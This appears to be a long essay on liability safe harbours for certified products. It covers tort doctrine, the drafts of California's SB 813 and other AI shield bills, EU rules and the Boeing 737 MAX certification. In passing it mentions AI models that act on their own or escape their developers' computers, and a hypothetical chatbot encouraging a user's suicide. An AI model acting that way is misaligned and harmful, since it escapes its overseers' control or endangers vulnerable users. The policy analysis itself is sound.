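# Certified-but-unsafe products and the case against compliance safe harbours for AI developers

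## Certificates, lawsuits and what a compliance safe harbour does

A compliance safe harbour, or "shield", is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it holds a safety certificate for its product or followed a safety standard. The FindLaw dictionary entry *Safe Harbor* defines the term more broadly as any provision that offers protection from a penalty or liability.

Governments control dangerous products in two ways. They write safety rules and have products checked against them before sale, and they let injured people sue afterwards. A check before sale can keep a bad product from reaching anyone, but the checker has to guess how the product will fail. A lawsuit comes too late for the first victims, but by then the failure is known, and the prospect of paying damages gives manufacturers a reason to take care. Most dangerous products face both controls. A safe harbour links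 them by giving a company protection in a later lawsuit if its product passed the check.

Certification is a formal statement by a public or private body that a product meets a safety standard. That body may be a regulator, as when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug. In aviation and some other fields, the manufacturer's own staff do much of the work on the regulator's behalf, which is called delegated certification. Private firms, such as the American testing company UL, certify many ordinary goods for a fee paid by the manufacturer.

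A certificate records that a product passed certain tests or met certain written requirements. It does not guarantee that the product is safe in every use, or even that it will work. In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, a 2024 Texas Supreme Court decision, Justice Lehrmann recalled an earlier case about a Kia whose front air bag failed to open in a collision. The car met the federal standard for air bags, but the crash test behind that standard measured how well an air bag protects people once it opens, not how often air bags fail to open.

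### Negligence, defect and strict liability

This section uses an invented example. A company sells an electric room heater. A mandatory federal standard requires a switch that cuts the power if the heater tips over. The heater has the switch, and a private laboratory has tested and certified it. One night, while the heater is standing upright, its plug overheats in the wall socket and the house burns down. A small fuse in the plug would have prevented the fire, but the standard does not mention plugs, and the company left the fuse out. The owner sues.

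Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of American judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, and courts often follow them but need not. The main factors are how likely the harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, writes this as an inequality in which a precaution is required when B < PL, where B is the precaution's burden and PL is the foreseeable risk it would remove, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose the fuse costs $3, and two in every 100,000 heaters without it will start a plug fire that does $400,000 of damage. The risk is then $8 a heater, which is more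 than the fuse costs, so a reasonable company would have fitted it.

A product defect is a fault in the product itself, and American law recognises three kinds. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2023) quoted the standard definitions in a case about a collapsed scaffold. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a loose wire in one heater. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The owner's complaint about the missing fuse is of this kind. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings. Courts commonly judge designs by the risk-utility test, which again compares B with PL. Some also or instead ask whether the danger is one an ordinary consumer would neither know of nor accept.

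Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Section 402A of the older Restatement (Second), which Pennsylvania follows, makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable even if it "has exercised all possible care", a phrase Justice Mundy quotes in the lead opinion in the scaffold case, *Michael and Melissa Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023). The owner of a heater with a loose wire therefore wins without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. For design defects, strict liability differs less from negligence, because the risk-utility test already depends on which precautions were worth their cost. The size of that difference strongly affects what a certificate can prove.

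### Five effects that compliance can have

At the weakest, a certificate has no effect because the court keeps it from the jury. Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold gave way under him. The manufacturer had an expert ready to testify that the scaffold met federal workplace rules and an industry standard, but the trial judge excluded the testimony. Jurors then asked whether the federal workplace safety agency inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency in any way. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defence counsel first covered its certification stickers, as Mundy recounts. The jury awarded $2.5 million. The evidence was excluded because strict liability concerns the condition of the product, while compliance with standards bears on how carefully the manufacturer behaved and may distract the jury. On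 this approach, the heater company could not mention its certificate if the owner sued in strict liability. Very few courts exclude such evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a law firm's note on the ruling, adds that only three justices joined the lead opinion, so the approach's future is uncertain even in Pennsylvania.

Nearly everywhere else, compliance is evidence of care or of a sound design. NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, a model instruction for New Mexico juries, says that compliance with industry or government standards is evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive". Courts also treat private certifications by firms such as UL as minimum requirements and not as an absolute defence, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Using Standards to Defend the Product*. The heater company shows the jury its certificate, the owner's engineer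 shows them the $3 fuse, and the jury decides. Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, thinks most courts in effect treat the certificate like an expert's opinion that the product is not unreasonably dangerous. But jurors can give such an opinion its proper weight only if they have some way of knowing how good it is.

A rebuttable presumption is stronger, because the court takes it as true until the other side produces evidence against it. Texas has had one since 2003, and Lehrmann lists ten other states with similar statutes. The Texas statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that complied with mandatory federal safety standards, provided those standards "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm". A parallel clause covers products that a federal agency approved before sale. To defeat the Texas presumption, the claimant must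 go beyond producing evidence and prove that the standard or approval process was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information to the government.

In the Honda case, a pickup truck struck a minivan in which Sarah Milburn, aged 23, was riding in the third-row middle seat. The seat's belt hung from the ceiling, and its detachable lower anchor was not attached, so her lap stayed unbelted when she buckled it. The crash left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers ran studies in which 50 of 53 people asked to fasten the same belt with the anchor detached did it wrongly. The jury put her damages at about $37 million, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million. In June 2024 the Texas Supreme Court overturned the award, so Honda owed her nothing.

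Federal rules expressly allowed the detachable belt, and the regulator had weighed the risk of misuse before allowing it in 2004. Seven of the nine justices held that proof of a dangerous design is therefore not enough to rebut the presumption. A claimant must show that the standard itself was inadequate, which will usually require a witness who knows how the agency reached its decision. Neither of Milburn's experts had examined that, and one had not read the standards. The two dissenters read the presumption as a way of drawing the jury's attention to compliance. The majority rejected that reading because it would have given a manufacturer in Texas little more protection than it gets in New Mexico.

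The Texas statute would probably not help the heater company, because the federal standard covers tipping over and the fire started in the plug. Kia lost the presumption for the same reason. If the standard had set requirements for plugs, and the regulator had considered requiring a fuse and decided against it, the presumption would apply. The owner would then have to challenge the regulator's decision as well as the heater.

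An affirmative defence, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when the plaintiff has proved their case. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02 Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a business that suffers a data breach has such a defence if it maintains and follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to an industry framework. The defence applies to tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) alleging that the business's failure to implement reasonable security controls led to the breach. If heater companies had the same kind of statute, the owner could prove everything about the fuse and still lose. The court would consider whether the heater matched the certificate, but not whether the certificate was adequate, unless the legislature had written in an exception for inadequate ones.

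The strongest effect is preemption, in which United States federal law displaces state law, including injury claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes three routes to it: Congress says so expressly, state law conflicts with federal law, or Congress has indicated that a whole area is closed to the states. If federal law preempted the heater claim, a judge could dismiss it without a jury hearing about the fuse. For consumer goods, however, the Consumer Product Safety Act, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides that compliance with federal product rules "shall not relieve any person from liability at common law". The next section stops states from imposing different safety standards for the same risk. A state therefore cannot order heater companies to depart from a federal standard, but its juries can still find that a heater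 that met the standard was defective.

Only the presumption, the affirmative defence and preemption protect a company from liability. Where compliance is merely evidence, it just gives the company an argument to make to the jury.

### Why obeying a safety rule is usually only evidence

American product liability law generally gives more weight to breaking a safety rule than to obeying one. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product whose design or warning violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. A jury may consider compliance, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". Negligence law has the same asymmetry. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), anyone who violates a safety statute without excuse is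 negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim.

Critics have long argued that if courts trust a regulator enough to condemn a company for breaking a rule, they should trust it enough to clear a company that followed the rule. The traditional answer is that most safety rules are minimums. Geistfeld traces this answer to an 1892 case in which a railway had taken every precaution that a statute required at a crossing. The US Supreme Court held that the railway's compliance did not prove it had taken ordinary care, because no legislature can fix in advance what ordinary care will require at every crossing.

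Geistfeld answers that the lopsided rule does defer to what regulators actually decided. In the heater case, they decided that a tip-over switch was worth its cost. A court can accept that decision and still hold the company liable for leaving out the fuse, since the agency never compared the fuse's $3 cost with the $8 risk of a plug fire. A company that leaves out the switch, however, has omitted a precaution that the agency did weigh and found worth its cost.

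Now suppose the agency had studied plug fires and rejected the fuse because it then cost $12. Since $12 is more than $8, a court that defers should let the company win outright. But that result holds only while the agency's figures remain accurate. If the price of fuses falls to $3, someone invents a cheaper device, or plug fires turn out to be far more common than anyone knew, the old decision no longer resolves the question before the court. The comments to section 4 come close to this. They allow a court to treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the issue in dispute, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. They give compliance little or no weight when the agency acted on false information or did not receive the information it needed.

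Geistfeld would make the defendant prove that a standard was meant to settle the whole question. He reasons that even the FDA, which oversees about a quarter of American consumer spending, cannot examine every aspect of every product, which I think is a practical point and hard to dispute.

In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, asked how rules for AI before release should interact with liability for harm afterwards. AI bills such as California's SB 813 have since proposed one answer, a liability shield for certified developers. Who pays when a certified product turns out to be dangerous, and how would such a shield affect the victims if a certified AI model caused a catastrophe?

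## Proposals to shield certified or compliant AI developers

Since 2025, legislators and policy writers in the United States have proposed several liability shields for AI developers. Some would protect developers that pass an outside check, and others would protect those that publish safety information. California's SB 813 went through the most versions. It initially offered nearly complete immunity for certified AI, but the version that became law less than eighteen months later contained no shield.

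### SB 813 as a full defence

On 26 March 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with a scheme for certifying AI. According to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and addressing dangers including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and AI models that act on their own or escape from their developer's computers. The Attorney General could approve or reject a plan but not change it, so each MRO would write the standard it applied.

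The certificate was an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage caused by the AI, except a claim of intentional misconduct. The only condition was that the certificate was in force when the injury happened. The Attorney General could later revoke an MRO's status, for instance because a model it had certified caused "a significant harm", but that would not have helped the person already hurt.

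Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. A group of academics and civil society experts told the legislature that independent experts could set strong standards and revise them as the technology changed, while still answering to government. The shield was meant to get developers to volunteer. According to the bill's findings, reducing litigation risk "encourages investment and fosters innovation" and will lead to a "race to the top" in safety. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, welcomed the voluntary design as a way to manage risk without heavy regulation. It also warned lawmakers against fixing expectations too early about which rules should exist and who should vouch for a company's good faith.

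The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become an MRO itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for the hearing on 29 April, reports Fathom's estimate that only a handful of bodies, including Fathom, had the expertise to qualify. A coalition of opponents doubted that any American organisation "other than perhaps the sponsor" could meet the requirements. Fathom's interest does not refute its arguments, but anyone planning to issue certificates had a reason to want the shield, because a certificate that defeats lawsuits is worth far more to a developer than one that merely looks good.

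### The Judiciary Committee's objections

The committee's staff liked the idea of independent experts checking whether developers follow good practice. They thought the only reward could be the trust that a certificate earns from customers and government buyers. They objected to "near total immunity", starting with the number of defendants it covered. The defence attached to the AI rather than to its developer, so anyone who used certified AI could invoke it.

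The staff's first example was a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public roads anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer, because deploying the cars despite a known problem is careless, perhaps reckless, but is not intentional killing. In the staff's second example, a certified companion chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. The user's family would lose its claim, even though another bill the same committee had recently considered would have created one for that situation.

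The fleet example also shows how the shield could discourage companies from looking for danger. A company that might be liable for carelessness has a reason to investigate a suspicious fault. If it is liable only for intentional harm, investigating can hurt it, because what it learns may later be used as evidence of intent. The staff concluded that businesses using certified AI would be better off not examining it.

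For developers, the staff predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which a company does only what the certificate requires. They contrasted SB 813, which set a ceiling on safeguards, with SB 1047, a 2024 bill vetoed by the governor that would have set a floor for developers of powerful models. This objection is slightly overstated. An MRO had to explain in its plan how it would deal with developers that fell short after certification, and which updates to a model would require a new certificate. A developer that stopped trying could therefore in principle lose its protection, though that would depend on the certifier.

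The staff had little confidence in the certifiers. MROs competing for developers' business would be tempted to lower their standards, and the worst penalty the bill provided was loss of designation. Each MRO would audit its own independence every year. The bill gave the Attorney General no set threshold for judging independence and no specific means of monitoring an MRO beyond reading its reports, yet required the office to designate at least one. The staff thought even a diligent certifier would miss some risks, because no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex system that keeps changing and operates in open-ended settings.

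Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was either unnecessary or harmful. Courts already let defendants argue that they took reasonable care by meeting a good standard, so a developer that met a good MRO standard could make that argument without a new law. The affirmative defence would change the outcome mainly where the standard was poor, and there it would defeat claims that victims ought to win. The argument is persuasive about who should win, but it leaves out the cost and uncertainty of litigating reasonable care in each case, which the bill's supporters wanted to reduce.

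The opposing coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity imagined an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if its certifier had already begun to decertify it. The coalition wanted to require developers to submit to regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must, instead of rewarding them for volunteering.

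Industry groups also opposed the bill, despite the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning, and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established international standards bodies and thought MROs would underrepresent industry.

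### From a defence to a piece of evidence

McNerney agreed at the April hearing to replace the affirmative defence, and the committee passed the bill by ten votes to none. The bill then went through five more rounds of substantial changes.

| Text | Who would assess the AI | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | MROs that the Attorney General designates | Affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
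| 1 May 2025 | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) that a new state commission designates | None stated |
| 16 June 2026 | AI auditors and IVOs, using the commission's standards | None stated, but failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability |
| 2 July 2026 | The same | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim |
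| 9 September 2026 (signed) | IVOs that the Government Operations Agency designates | The same as in July |

The May 2025 presumption was weak because a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In Texas, by contrast, a plaintiff has to prove that the government's standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer misled the regulator. Someone who sues for negligence in California must prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption of care that gives way to contrary evidence would have changed few cases. It also covered only developers, so it would not have protected the fleet company in the staff's example. It offered no obvious help against strict liability claims either, since these do not depend on whether the developer took reasonable care.

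The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, held the bill on 23 May 2025. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the liability clause. The new version turned the certifiers into independent verification organizations (IVOs) and gave the Attorney General's role to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. IVOs would still certify models, but each applicant would now have to propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, with measurable targets, and explain how it would watch for new risks when someone modified a model after certification.

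Without the shield, developers had less reason to take part. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". In its letter in the same document, Fathom still listed "legal risk mitigation" among the bill's aims. It compared IVOs to the private board that writes American accounting standards, the federal government's cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED ratings for green buildings. These schemes are successful, but none certifies that a product will not injure people. In a later letter, Fathom instead described the incentive as a competitive advantage for verified companies.

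Under the June version, the commission's seven members would write minimum standards for checking that an AI system met California law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the law's requirements. IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standards. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be only advisory or would become benchmarks in practice.

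Amendments that McNerney accepted at a hearing on 1 July added the clause on lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists it among changes made in response to feedback from interested groups. The same analysis quotes a letter about a companion bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the current AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standard procedures and a strong framework for governing auditors' conduct. They wrote this more than a year after the first version of SB 813, which would have let a certificate from this field defeat almost any injury claim.

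The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the bill to cost the state an unknown amount, probably tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August McNerney also dropped the commission and its two sets of standards, and gave a smaller task to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. The Assembly passed the final version on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0.

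### The law as signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first law of its kind in the nation and describes the framework as voluntary, so nobody has to hire an IVO. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO.

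The law no longer refers to certifying models. An IVO is an auditor with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The clause on lawsuits, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies to an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", but does not specify that an IVO must have done the audit. The clause also depends on the state identifying standards, now a task for working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

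The California clause makes such an audit relevant but not conclusive. The great majority of states treat compliance the same way, as evidence for the jury. The clause probably makes it harder for a judge to exclude the audit entirely, as the Pennsylvania court excluded the scaffold's certification.

The law could also work against developers. Failing to meet a standard does not create liability "solely" for that reason, so a plaintiff could still offer the failure as some evidence of carelessness. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the bill to the end, feared that giving audits a role in litigation would make a voluntary audit "a de facto expectation". A developer without an audit might have to explain to a jury why it had skipped one. That is a fair reading, and the pressure to get an audit supplies some of the incentive that the bill lost when the shield was removed.

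The rules on independence loosened in the last week. The text of 24 August defined an IVO as an auditor with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A revision two days later removed the word "financial" and allowed an IVO to take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, so long as the fee does not depend on the result. This condition prevents a developer from tying the fee to a favourable result, but it does less to stop an auditor that relies on repeat business from a few large developers from favouring them.

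By then the bill's supporters included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic said that independent evaluators would "check the homework" of AI developers. In its letter, as CalMatters reproduces it, the company asks for safeguards that independent experts evaluate, but not for protection from lawsuits.

### Shields for misuse, professional errors and mass harm

Other proposals limit protection to particular kinds of claim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by the American AI policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes protecting certified developers from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. As in the first version of SB 813, private bodies under government supervision would certify developers that chose to take part. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to plan an attack, the victims could not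 sue the developer, but people hurt by a malfunction of the model itself could.

This narrower shield has a better rationale than a general one because a developer has less control over what strangers do with its product than over how it designs and tests it. But harm from misuse can be hard to separate from harm from bad design. Developers build safeguards to stop misuse, and when one fails, the victim will blame the design and the developer will blame the criminal. Several of the dangers that SB 813 originally required certifiers to address, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, are largely dangers of misuse, so Ball's shield would remove much of a victim's claim in those cases.

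The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer serves a client using an AI tool that makes an error. Developers would not need a certificate, but they would have to publish technical documentation, including a model card (a summary of how a model was trained and tested, and of its limits). They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. The reasoning is that an informed professional can catch the tool's mistakes. The client could still sue the professional, so the shield shifts responsibility rather than removing it. That would be little help in a catastrophe, because most victims would not be clients of a professional using the tool.

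Illinois SB 3444, of 2026, by contrast, covers the largest harms. It would protect a developer from claims over "critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or enormous financial damage, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Carelessness alone would therefore not remove the protection. A developer that agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements would count as complying. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), citing Wired, reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI later disavowed the shield.

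SB 3444 reverses the usual relation between danger and responsibility, because a developer could be sued for carelessly injuring one person but not for carelessly injuring a great many. Extreme losses might exceed anything a company or its insurer could pay, which is an argument for capping damages or creating a public compensation fund. SB 3444 instead gives the developer immunity in exchange for paperwork, including a published report that need not satisfy anyone that the model is safe.

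Illinois then enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year and give them the material they need. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to undergo reviews by licensed IVOs twice a year. If audits are compulsory, the state does not need to offer a shield to persuade developers to accept them. Supporters of a shield then need another reason for it, such as the cost of litigation or the risk that juries will get technical questions wrong.

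In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued for compulsory testing. He proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of AI models that failed.

### Bessent's case against exemptions

Six days after Newsom signed SB 813, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI companies should not receive liability exemptions. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026), he said the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold the creators of AI liable for what they build. Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, describes the testimony as a warning about calls from AI leaders for any kind of exemption. Pringle (2026),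 in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes Bessent repeating the point a week later: "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

This is the same argument about incentives that the California committee's staff had made the year before, now from a senior member of a Republican administration. The argument, stated this broadly, applies to a shield for certified developers as much as to a blanket exemption. A supporter of certification could answer that a conditional shield creates its own incentive, because uncertified developers stay fully liable. That is true, but the incentive covers only what the certifier checks. If nobody thought to test for a danger, neither a test nor the threat of a lawsuit would push the certified developer to guard against it.

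### Proposals to make lawsuits easier

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, published the ARCH model bill, a template for legislators to adopt. The bill would impose strict liability on AI developers rather than shield them, so a certificate showing that the developer took care would not be a defence.

A negligence claim depends on whether the developer should have foreseen a danger and taken a precaution against it, which is hard to establish for a technology whose failures surprise its own makers. Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm regardless, which gives it a reason to look for dangers that no standard mentions. But even a developer that did everything reasonable would have to pay, and some useful models might never be released.

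In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft, probably this one, meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. Trahan had also written the Great American AI Act draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte. One legislator could therefore favour both compulsory audits and easier lawsuits, as American law already combines the two for most dangerous products.

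### What compliance proves in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

If a product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. Compliance does not create a presumption that the product is safe. The court considers the relevant safety requirements along with everything else that affects how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and it may still find a compliant product defective.

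The one narrow exception is that a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect exists because the law required it. If the standard for the heater in the previous section had forbidden fuses in plugs, the company could argue that the law required the dangerous design. It has no such defence if the standard merely failed to mention fuses, because the company then chose to leave the fuse out.

A separate defence, which may matter more for AI, protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A certifier's failure to notice a defect does not show that nobody could have discovered it. Member states may restrict this defence in some circumstances.

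Illinois SB 3444 would have given developers more protection from liability for agreeing to follow European safety requirements than European courts give them for complying. Under the bill, that agreement could have met the condition for immunity from claims over mass harm. A European court would treat compliance as one consideration in deciding whether a developer's product was defective.

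## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification and the families' claims

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency on which Dario Amodei based his proposal for testing AI models, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air dived into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

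The most detailed account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and judged both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and quote Boeing's internal emails at length.

### The type certificate and Boeing's 1,500 representatives

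A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets federal safety standards, and the FAA must find that it does. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. A company that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, which is usually quicker and cheaper because the FAA concentrates on the changes.

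Boeing took this route with the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing also obtained an exception from a modern requirement for a system that ranks cockpit warnings by urgency, after arguing that fitting one to a 737 would be impractical and too expensive.

The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, created in 2005, lets a manufacturer's employees inspect, test and approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, known as authorized representatives. They worked for the FAA in law, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Previously, the FAA had appointed such people individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the ODA, Boeing chose them, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers.

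Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. The safety record also seemed to support the system, since American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep for itself anything new or critical to safety.

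By 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, according to an international panel of regulators whose findings the House committee reproduces. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The Department of Transportation's inspector general put the total staff at 42. The office covered every Boeing airliner, with two technical staff for each model, and its engineers did their own certification work as well as checking Boeing's. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval.

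Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in the same month. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

### How MCAS changed during development

In 2011 Boeing was losing customers to the more fuel-efficient Airbus A320neo and decided it had no time to design a new aircraft. It fitted the 737 with larger engines instead. The old engines were only 17 inches off the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

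The new position changed how the aircraft flew when its nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, grows too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to push the nose up further. In one steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, although federal rules require it to change smoothly. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

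The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. Angle-of-attack sensors were known to be fragile. Birds and airport equipment had damaged them at least 140 times in the United States since the early 1990s, by Bloomberg's count.

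Boeing had already put a safer MCAS on a military refuelling tanker. That version compared two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, with limited force. A pilot could override it by pulling back on the control column.

MCAS on the MAX was also limited at first. It activated only when a high angle of attack coincided with strong acceleration, a combination rare on airline flights, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. If the sensor still showed a high angle after a pilot had corrected the movement, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

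#### The hazard rating

Boeing's use of a single sensor depended on how it rated the danger of a failure. Aviation engineers grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a catastrophic failure is one expected to kill several people. Under FAA guidance, no single faulty component should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing could therefore justify relying on one sensor only if it could show that pilots would prevent a sensor failure from bringing down the aircraft.

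Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for, and switch off the stabilizer's motor. FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for this. On that assumption, Boeing rated the failure as hazardous in the steep test turn and less severe in ordinary flight.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as November 2012, when two of its test pilots faced the failure in a simulator. One recovered in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, since some airline pilots might also be slow, but Boeing did not change it.

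Boeing recorded the result of the slow test in six internal coordination sheets between July 2015 and June 2018. At least four authorized representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received them. The House committee found no sign that anyone passed the information to the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record of having done so. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he had not known about the test, or that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

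Other employees came close to identifying the fault. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually lose control of the aircraft's trim. Participants in a meeting two days later decided that no redesign was necessary.

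#### What pilots were told

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX with computer-based lessons and no simulator sessions. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as something new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside Boeing and describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

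On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers had approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask for MCAS to be removed from the flight manual. He wrote that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

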